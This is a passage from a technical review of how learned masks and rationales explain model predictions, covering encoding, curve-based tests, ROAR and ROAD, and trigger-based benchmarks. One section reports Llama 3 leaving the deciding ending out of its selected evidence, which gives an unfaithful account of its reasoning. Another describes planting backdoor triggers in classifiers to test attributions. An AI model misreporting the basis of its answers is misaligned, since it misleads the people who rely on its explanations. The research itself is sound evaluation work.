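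The predictor must also work for every possible subset of inputs, which is difficult because, as Ellinson and colleagues point out, the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Jethani and colleagues tested EVAL-X on data with eleven inputs by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets, and EVAL-X gave similar results to those models. The same check is infeasible for an image, which has far too many subsets.

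Ellinson and colleagues' method, Hide&Seek, keeps the joint training but replaces each hidden input with a random draw from that input's values in the data. To tell which inputs were hidden, the predictor would have to learn how the inputs normally vary together and notice combinations that don't fit. Hide&Seek's median rate of keeping the controlling input was 100%, and it still kept that input more than 99.4% of the time when Ellinson and colleagues made the inputs strongly correlated. It trained and ran in five seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and well over an hour for INVASE.

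I expect the protection to be weaker for images, because independently drawn pixels look like noise next to real strokes and may reveal what the mask kept. Ellinson and colleagues tried handwritten 3s and 8s, but they judged the masks by whether the marked patches looked sensible, which can't rule out that the shape of the mask encoded the answer.

Even a randomly masked evaluator such as EVAL-X can give high scores to masks that have little to do with the classifier. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) explained a classifier's predictions on film reviews by picking the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. They used nothing else from the classifier. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy with ten words and 92.4% with 100, while the classifier's own accuracy was 92.5%. These words are evidence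 for the label, but the explanation would be identical for any other classifier that gave the same answer.

### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, ask whether knowing which inputs a mask keeps helps predict the label beyond what the values of those inputs already reveal. Checking only whether the mask's shape predicts the label isn't enough, because a legitimate mask of a handwritten 8 may follow the strokes. Its shape then predicts "8", but so do the values of the pixels it keeps.

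Let v be the set of kept inputs, a their values, and E_v a variable that is 1 when the method chooses v and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes information about the label y in the choice of mask if, for some masks that it produces with positive probability, y still depends on E_v once x_v = a is known. In the four-pixel example, both classes are equally likely when the left pixel is grey, but also knowing that the network chose to keep that pixel makes class A certain.

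The definition also covers control flow. In one of the paper's examples, three inputs a, b and c are fair coin flips. The label copies a with probability 0.9 when c = 1, and copies b with probability 0.9 when c = 0. A mask shows only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0. Someone who sees only that a = 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, since a is relevant only half the time. Someone who also knows how the mask chose a can infer that c = 1 and raise the probability to 0.9.

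EVAL-X scores a mask by the average log-probability of the label given the kept values, so scores closer to zero are better. This mask scores −0.44. Adding c would improve the score to −0.33, so the complete explanation does score better. But a mask that always shows a scores −0.61, and one that always shows c scores −0.69. Among masks that keep only one input, the one that encodes therefore scores best. Puli and colleagues call EVAL-X a weak detector because only its best possible score rules out encoding.

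REAL-X trains its masking network on the same kind of score. With a penalty of λ per input, the best REAL-X mask in this example keeps two inputs when λ is below 0.12, and one of them must be c whenever a and b differ. When λ is between 0.12 and 0.25, the best mask keeps only a or b, whichever c selects. With a jointly trained predictor, the mask could drop c at any positive λ. Training the predictor on random masks therefore worsens the score for omitting c, but a large enough sparsity penalty still makes the best mask omit it.

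Puli and colleagues found this in practice. They made images from four patches. A colour on the left determines which of two animal photographs on the right sets the label. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it showed the animal that set the label in every image, and never the colour. In a simpler simulation, at least 80% of its masks did the same.

They also compared three tests on masks they built by hand for these images. ROAR hides the kept patches and checks whether a retrained model can still predict the label from the rest. STRIPE-X, their own test, takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts 20 times the information that the choice of patches adds beyond the patches' values. Higher is better in every column.

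| Mask | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right patch | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position stands for the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Patch chosen to suggest the known answer | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Relevant animal without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding masks the same score as the complete explanation. Once the relevant animal is hidden, the colour and the other animal no longer predict the label, so the mask seems to have selected everything relevant. STRIPE-X scores every encoding mask below −0.69, the score for a mask that gives no information about the label, and scores the non-encoding masks above it. However, another trained network has to estimate the extra information, and multiplying its errors by 20 could give a non-encoding mask a bad score. Puli and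 colleagues acknowledge this risk.

### Rationales for text

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a masking network together with a predictor on text. The masking network picks a short piece of the text, called a rationale, and the predictor predicts the label from that piece alone. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the joint objective as the prediction error on the selected words plus a term that favours short, compact rationales. Training doesn't require people to mark the correct rationales.

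That objective does not stop the network from encoding the answer in its choice of tokens. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a network that selects a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. Most reviews contain both, so neither mark predicts sentiment until the network starts choosing between them. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns more generally that this kind of training risks creating spurious correlations even in clean datasets. It describes a text as a real rationale mixed with trivial patterns independent of the label. A selector makes these patterns predictive if it picks one for positive texts and another for negative texts.

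Later papers call the result degeneration. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports it in most cases for the network it used, usually as a code based on position that tended to involve the first sentence. The paper divides each document into ten parts and rejects a trained model if the share of rationales from any part differs by more than 20% between classes. This check is sensible and takes little compute, but it would miss a code that uses the full stop and the comma, which can occur anywhere.

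*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes another remedy, which adds a predictor that reads the words left out of the rationale. This could catch a punctuation code, because the real evidence would still be among those words. It would probably not catch a missing control flow feature, for the same reason that ROAR doesn't. The paper also notes that these methods have produced poor rationales with pre-trained language models, so stronger networks haven't solved the problem.

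### What the mask explains in each setting

If the explained model is frozen, the mask explains how that model responds to composite inputs. This setting is the safest against encoding because the model can't learn a new code. The masking network can still exploit responses the model already has, as with the masks that turned a bird into a frog, and a replacement learned with the mask can also carry information. For text, *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) includes a baseline of this kind, which trains its selectors against a predictor already fitted to full texts.

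A predictor trained on random masks is a new model, so the mask shows which inputs are evidence for the label. Puli and colleagues distinguish between using labels from the dataset, in which case the mask explains the data, and using labels produced by an existing model, in which case it shows which inputs predict that model's output. I think even the second version is not faithful to the model, because if two inputs are always identical and the model uses only one, the mask may show the other. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) makes a related objection to REAL-X, that it finds the key features for its own predictor but not for other models.

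The risk that the mask's shape encodes the answer is greatest when the predictor trains on the masks it will receive. Training a classifier alongside the masking network, as Phang and colleagues and *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* do, also lets the classifier adapt to the masks. The mask can then explain at most the new pair of networks, and many people argue that it does so by construction. According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), a classifier that uses only the rationale ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

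This is true of the predictor in a narrow sense. It receives only the masked input, so something in that input must account for its output. But the masked input includes the positions of the gaps, which the masking network chose after reading the whole input. In the four-pixel example, the grey pixel on the left does cause the predictor to answer "A", but the masking network compared the inner pixels, and nobody has explained that network. The argument by construction works only if the choice of inputs carries no information beyond their values, and the design doesn't guarantee that.

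### When a language model picks the words

A language model can omit a controlling input from the words it selects, even without a jointly trained predictor. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of artificial film reviews and select the words that mattered. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The prompt told the model to include every word it had based its selection on.

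In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film and left out the ending. For a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, it selected "hollow". When the ending swapped which adjective applied to the film, it selected "resplendent". The explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below the −0.69 threshold for encoding.

The reviews are artificial, the score covers only the five most common selections, and Llama 3 is an old model, so the 70% may not hold for current systems. A person might also name just the adjective if asked the same question. Still, anyone who saw only the selected words would conclude that the ending didn't matter, even though changing it reverses which adjective describes the film.

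## Tests of whether masks leave out evidence the model uses

In most of the examples so far, researchers knew which inputs the model used, so they could see what the mask had missed. With an ordinary classifier nobody knows this, so people rely on insertion and deletion curves. If an insertion curve uses the same replacement as the search for a preservation mask, it measures what the mask was optimized for, at several mask sizes, so a good score shows little more than a low training error would. The same is true when deletion curves are used to test deletion masks.

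### What each curve can reveal

Each curve can also fail to detect missing evidence, whatever the replacement. The table compares two rankings for the earlier models with inputs x₁ and x₂, after adding a third input that neither model uses. The first ranking puts x₁ first, the unused input second and x₂ last, so x₂ is effectively missing. The other puts x₂ second. The table gives the average output over the four points of each curve, with a replacement of 0.

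| Model | Curve | x₂ ranked last | x₂ ranked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input nearly enough: σ(4(x₁ + x₂) − 2) | insertion (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| | deletion (lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Both inputs needed: σ(4(x₁ + x₂) − 6) | insertion (higher is better) | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| | deletion (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.25 |

When one input is nearly enough, x₁ alone brings the insertion curve close to its maximum, so leaving out x₂ lowers the insertion score by only 0.03. The deletion curve shows the omission, because the output stays high after x₁ is removed and falls only when x₂ is removed too. When the model needs both inputs, the insertion curve shows the omission, and the deletion curve barely changes.

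A high insertion score therefore shows that the top-ranked pixels are sufficient, but it can't show that the mask left nothing out, because further evidence can barely raise the curve once those pixels are in place. Even the bad scores in the table can be recognized as bad only by comparison with a better ranking, which isn't available for an unfamiliar model. Neither curve can detect that a mask has omitted an absent feature if the replacement value is the same as the feature's original value.

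### Scoring with a replacement the mask has not seen

The simplest fix is to score the mask with a different fill. Two recent studies kept the same saliency maps and changed only the fill, but neither tested learned masks.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. The researchers deleted patches in four ways. They filled them with black, white or the lowest intensity in each scan, or used attention masking to remove them from the transformer's computation. The black and white values were outside the range of the scans. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

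| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the fill had more effect on how well the test separated any method from chance than on which methods led. HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random ranking with black patches, and much better with attention masking. Black patches probably disrupt the model so badly that it hardly matters which ones the test removes first, as with the missingness bias described earlier. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the fill, but the same two methods led under every fill. Although those two swapped places, they were never more than 0.010 apart and their confidence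 intervals overlap.

The second study, Kakati and Puhan's preprint *MambaLIFT* (2026), describes a method for explaining an image classifier called VMamba. Their score is the gap between two curves, one for removing the least important pixels first and one for removing the most important first. On 1,000 images, with removed pixels replaced by the average colour, MambaLIFT beat the older method MambaLRP by 0.28 on the smaller of two models and 0.09 on the larger. With a blur as the replacement, the 95% intervals for its lead were 0.003 to 0.118 on the smaller model and −0.029 to 0.087 on the larger. Most of the advantage disappeared, and it became uncertain which method scored higher on the larger model.

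Kakati and Puhan used the average-colour test to choose the settings for both methods, which is a mild form of the same circularity, although they did so on a separate set of images. They tried 15 combinations of settings for MambaLIFT and five for MambaLRP, which may have given MambaLIFT a further advantage on that test.

### Retraining after removal

A different fill still produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) deal with this by retraining the classifier, in a test called ROAR. The test ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered images. If the top-ranked pixels held the information that matters, the new classifier should do badly. They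 tested 18 gradient-based rankings on three datasets and trained five networks for every setting.

ResNet-50 classifies 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar fill rather than from lost information, which is why the test retrains the network. After retraining, replacing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than replacing random pixels did. Replacing those ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, which combine maps from many noisy copies of an image, lowered it far more.

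ROAR can reveal omissions because it tests the pixels a mask leaves out. If a network retrained without the highlighted pixels is still accurate, the rest of the image contains enough evidence for the label, but the explained model may not have used that evidence. Suppose every ship in a dataset is on blue water, and the classifier recognises ships by the water alone. A mask that shows only the water is complete. But a network retrained without the water will learn to recognise hulls, and its high accuracy will make the mask look useless.

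Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original one, but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original too. They also note that when inputs are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until the last copy is removed. In that case, a mask that shows only one of two copies scores as badly as a mask that shows neither.

They also tried the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and retrains on those. It barely distinguished the methods, which is unsurprising given that a model retrained on a random tenth of the pixels already reaches 63.53% accuracy.

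### When the shape of the hole gives the answer away

Retraining has a further flaw, which resembles the codes that masking networks learn. A new classifier can read the class from the outline of the missing region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate this effect from the effect of the remaining pixels. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling. With I again standing for mutual information,

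I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the pixels once the mask is known, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third is the class information the shape adds once the filled image is known, so it is zero if the fill makes the shape obvious.

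Suppose the class depends only on whether an object is on the left or the right, and both sides are equally common. A perfect mask removes the object. The remaining pixels contain no class information, but the position of the hole contains one bit. If the hole is visible, the sum is 0 + 1 − 0, so a retrained classifier is always right and the perfect mask gets the worst possible score. If a fill hides the hole completely, the sum is 0 + 1 − 1, and the classifier can only guess.

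Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks of CIFAR-10 images, without the pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. So a retrained network may stay accurate because it uses the mask's shape rather than evidence that the mask omitted.

Rong and colleagues address this with a fill that is hard to spot. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If neighbours are missing too, they solve for all the missing pixels together. They then add a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averages. They also compared how two versions of the test rank the same eight saliency methods, using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement.

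| Versions compared | Average colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important removed first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important removed first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important removed first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important removed first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With this fill, retraining hardly changes the rankings, so Rong and colleagues leave it out and call the resulting test ROAD. Evaluating one method then takes 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. However, consistency between tests doesn't show that they are right. The two removal orders also shouldn't agree completely, because removing the least important pixels first traces an insertion curve backwards, and insertion and deletion detect different omissions. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement might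 not be desirable.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that ROAR scores often improved when they processed saliency maps in ways that use neither the model nor the data, and so can't add information about the model. The improvement was associated with blurrier masks, and ROAD showed the same pattern. One likely reason is that a single missing pixel can be closely estimated from the pixels around it, since direct neighbours in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, whereas the middle of a large missing block is much harder to reconstruct.

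This bias favours learned masks, because smoothness penalties and coarse grids make them blurry. It may explain why smoothing alone brought InputIBA level with the best methods in the retraining test by Zhang and colleagues. ROAD is still used to check for leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD scores with a standard deviation of at most 0.003 over three random seeds. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but they could still reflect the preference for blur.

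### Training the explained model on masked inputs

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to include masked inputs when training the model being explained. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) calls this Counterfactual Training. It argues that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, but a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on the random seed and on tendencies the network had before training. The paper doesn't claim that Counterfactual Training removes these influences entirely.

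This method helps find omissions because it makes the model's output on the discarded part alone meaningful. But it can't be used to check a model that is already in service. It may also change the evidence the model uses, because a network that often lacks some inputs can learn to rely on several redundant ones.

The same paper compares methods of searching for important features. Only its own method, a local search run in parallel from many starting points, consistently beats random search. It is therefore useful to compare any learned mask with random masks of the same size, using the same number of model runs. If a random mask scores better on the objective the learned mask was optimised for, the learned mask may have left out evidence simply because the optimiser failed.

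### Reaching the same output by another route

Even a score computed with a fill that was not used to optimise the mask can mislead, because the masked image may produce the right output through features the model did not use in its original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. They demonstrate it in the most circular case, by directly optimising the insertion curve, which is normally used for evaluation.

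The EQO method learns five nested masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. It optimises each mask to maximise the class score, with a penalty that keeps the mask's area near its target and no smoothness term. Averaging the five masks gives a ranking of the pixels. During optimisation, EQO replaces the removed pixels with a new random colour at every step, which doesn't exactly match the test's constant fill of zeros.

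To check the route, Zhang and McMillan look at the last block of feature channels before the classifier's final layers. On the original image, they switch off channels one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the class probability most, until the probability has halved. These channels supported the original prediction. They then repeat the insertion test with the same channels switched off and compute

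ρ = (insertion area with the channels off) / (insertion area with all channels on)

If the model scores the masked images using the same channels as for the originals, ρ should be low. A value near 1 means the model scores the masked images some other way. The table gives the results on 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | ρ, VGG-16 | ρ, ResNet-50 |
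|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 0.102 | 0.139 | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.473 | 0.516 | 0.130 | 0.149 | 0.368 | 0.408 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.185 | 0.207 | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.360 | 0.422 |

EQO has by far the best insertion scores, but about four fifths of each score remains without the channels that supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels left every method's score almost unchanged, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the other methods' low values of ρ. EQO also has the worst deletion scores in the table. Its top-ranked pixels are enough to produce the class, but removing them doesn't lower the class score quickly, because the original evidence is still there.

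A test on a completely black image confirms that the masks can create evidence. Zhang and McMillan used EQO to look for a mask that would make the classifier predict a chosen class. The replacement was the average colour, so the mask could form a black pattern on grey. EQO found such a mask for 94.7% of the classes with VGG-16 and 97.1% with ResNet-50.

While the mask is being learned, their remedy, ClipGrad, compares each layer's activations on the masked image with those on the original, and blocks any part of the gradient that would push an activation further from its original value. The version in the table lowered the success rate on black images to 0.1% and still gave better insertion scores than Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. A looser version reached 0.566 and 0.626 on insertion, with slightly higher values of ρ.

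One variant of ClipGrad had a ρ of only 0.424 on VGG-16 but still succeeded on 95.2% of the black images, so ρ alone may not reveal the problem. On a vision transformer, where the test hides patches instead of channels, ρ didn't distinguish EQO from two ordinary saliency methods. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that switching off channels may put the network into unnatural states, and that no particular value of ρ marks an explanation as unfaithful.

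The results are fairly reassuring about established learned masks. Extremal perturbations, which are smooth, had about the same ρ as Grad-CAM. But a low ρ doesn't mean a mask is complete. If a photograph contains two robins and the mask shows one, the model will use the same robin channels for the masked image as for the original, and ρ will be low even though half the evidence is missing. A high ρ is more informative about omission, because it shows that the model relies on different features when given only the kept pixels. This suggests that the mask hid at least some of the evidence behind the original prediction.

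### Planting the evidence

The most direct test trains the model to rely on a cue that the tester controls. For example, the tester can add a small square to some training images and label them all "robin", so that the trained model answers "robin" whenever the square appears. Security researchers call this learned response a backdoor or trojan, and the square its trigger. A good mask for such an answer should include the trigger.

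Planting a trigger also solves the problem of how to replace the highlighted pixels, because the tester has the same image without the trigger. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) restores those pixels from the clean image instead of erasing them. If the mask covers the trigger, this removes the trigger and leaves an ordinary photograph with no visible hole, so the shape of the mask can reveal very little about the class.

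When the trigger's position is known, the share of the trigger that a mask keeps is a better measure than average error across all pixels, as long as the mask's total area is reported too. A trigger of 16 × 16 pixels covers 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image, so a mask that shows nothing has an average error of only 0.5%, while one that shows the whole trigger and a surrounding area ten times as large has an average error of 5%. The total area is needed because a random mask that keeps 20% of the image also keeps 20% of the trigger on average.

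How often learned masks find a known cue depends on the cue's role. In the experiments described earlier, a mask found the cloud that indicated a tank, but masking networks often missed an input that determined which other inputs mattered.

A trigger is easy for a mask to find because it is compact, strong and sufficient by itself. A mask can find it and still leave out weaker evidence elsewhere. Planting harder cues would test for the omissions described in earlier sections. Two triggers, each sufficient by itself, would show whether the mask reveals both. A faint pattern spread over the whole image would test the effect of the sparsity and smoothness penalties. A class that the model predicts only when a mark is missing would test whether the replacement can reveal absent features. In each case, the tester should first add and remove the cue and check that the output changes, to confirm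 that the model learned it.

### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

Sometimes a mask looks wrong because the model uses evidence that no person would. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes CIFAR-10 classifiers that stay confident when 95% of the image is hidden and people can't recognise anything in the remaining pixels. It finds these pixels with a faster, gradient-based version of the search for sufficient input subsets. It also finds that pixels near the image border can be sufficient on ImageNet.

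Classifiers trained on the kept pixels alone reach high accuracy on test images, so these pixels contain patterns that predict the labels in these datasets, and the subsets aren't necessarily artefacts. The paper contrasts the subsets with adversarial examples, which depend on altered pixels. Given the results of Rong and colleagues, anyone repeating this experiment should also train a classifier on the shapes of the subsets to check how much of the accuracy comes from the positions of the kept pixels.

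A strange-looking mask may therefore accurately show what is sufficient for the model, and a smoothness penalty that replaces it with a tidy outline of the object could hide a real fault. If 5% of the pixels are enough, the other 95% may well contain other sets of pixels that are also sufficient. The paper reports that combining several networks, or hiding random inputs during training, can reduce the problem.

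### A checking procedure

The following steps can detect evidence that the model uses but a learned mask leaves out, and none of them requires retraining the model or the mask. Each step detects some omissions and misses others.

| Step | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the output on the masked input with the original output | many weak pieces of evidence that add up | redundant evidence, or support and counter-evidence that cancel out |
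| Learn the mask again with a lower penalty | evidence that was worth slightly less than its penalty | absent features, if the replacement equals their value |
| Learn and score the mask with other replacements | evidence that the first replacement supplied or left in place | rare absent features, and anything that every replacement restores |
| Start the search from different masks | alternatives that are equally good | a slightly weaker alternative that always loses |
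| Use both preservation and deletion | redundant inputs (deletion) and inputs that work only together (preservation) | evidence too weak for either penalty |
| Run the model on the discarded part alone | a second set that is sufficient by itself | evidence that works only with the kept part |

The first step would detect the 100 weak background pixels in the earlier example. It also makes sense to lower the sparsity penalty by factors of ten and a hundred and note the order in which new regions appear.

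The replacements should differ in kind, such as a constant colour, a strong blur and random training inputs. This choice can matter a lot. When Kakati and Puhan changed their method's reference image from the average colour to black, the rank correlation between the two sets of maps was only 0.11. Scoring each mask with the replacements it wasn't trained on is also useful. If the output changes a lot, the kept part was sufficient only with the replacement used in training.

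If two regions are equally good and the starting masks are random, ten searches will all find the same region only about once in 500 tries. Some starting masks should cover the edges of the image as well as the centre. A masking network has no starting mask for each input, but fitting separate masks to a sample of inputs can show whether its masks regularly leave something out.

Another test runs the model on the discarded part alone, by restoring the region the mask replaced and replacing the region it kept. If a mask shows only x₁, this test detects the omission of x₂ in the model where either input alone is nearly enough, but misses it in the model that needs both, because there x₂ looks unimportant by itself.

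The model may also classify the discarded part of an image confidently because of the shape of the hole left by the mask. Applying the same mask to photographs of other classes is a quick check. If the model still predicts the original class, the shape is causing the prediction, as in the test with black images.

With three penalties, three replacements and ten starting masks, varying one choice at a time takes 14 masks for each objective, or 28 in total. At 300 steps per mask, that is 8,400 steps for one image, compared with 54,000 for every combination. Varying one choice at a time can miss evidence that appears only when two choices change together. In the Macintosh example, if "jesus" is rare in the training messages, the mask will show its absence only when the replacements are random training messages and the penalty is very low.
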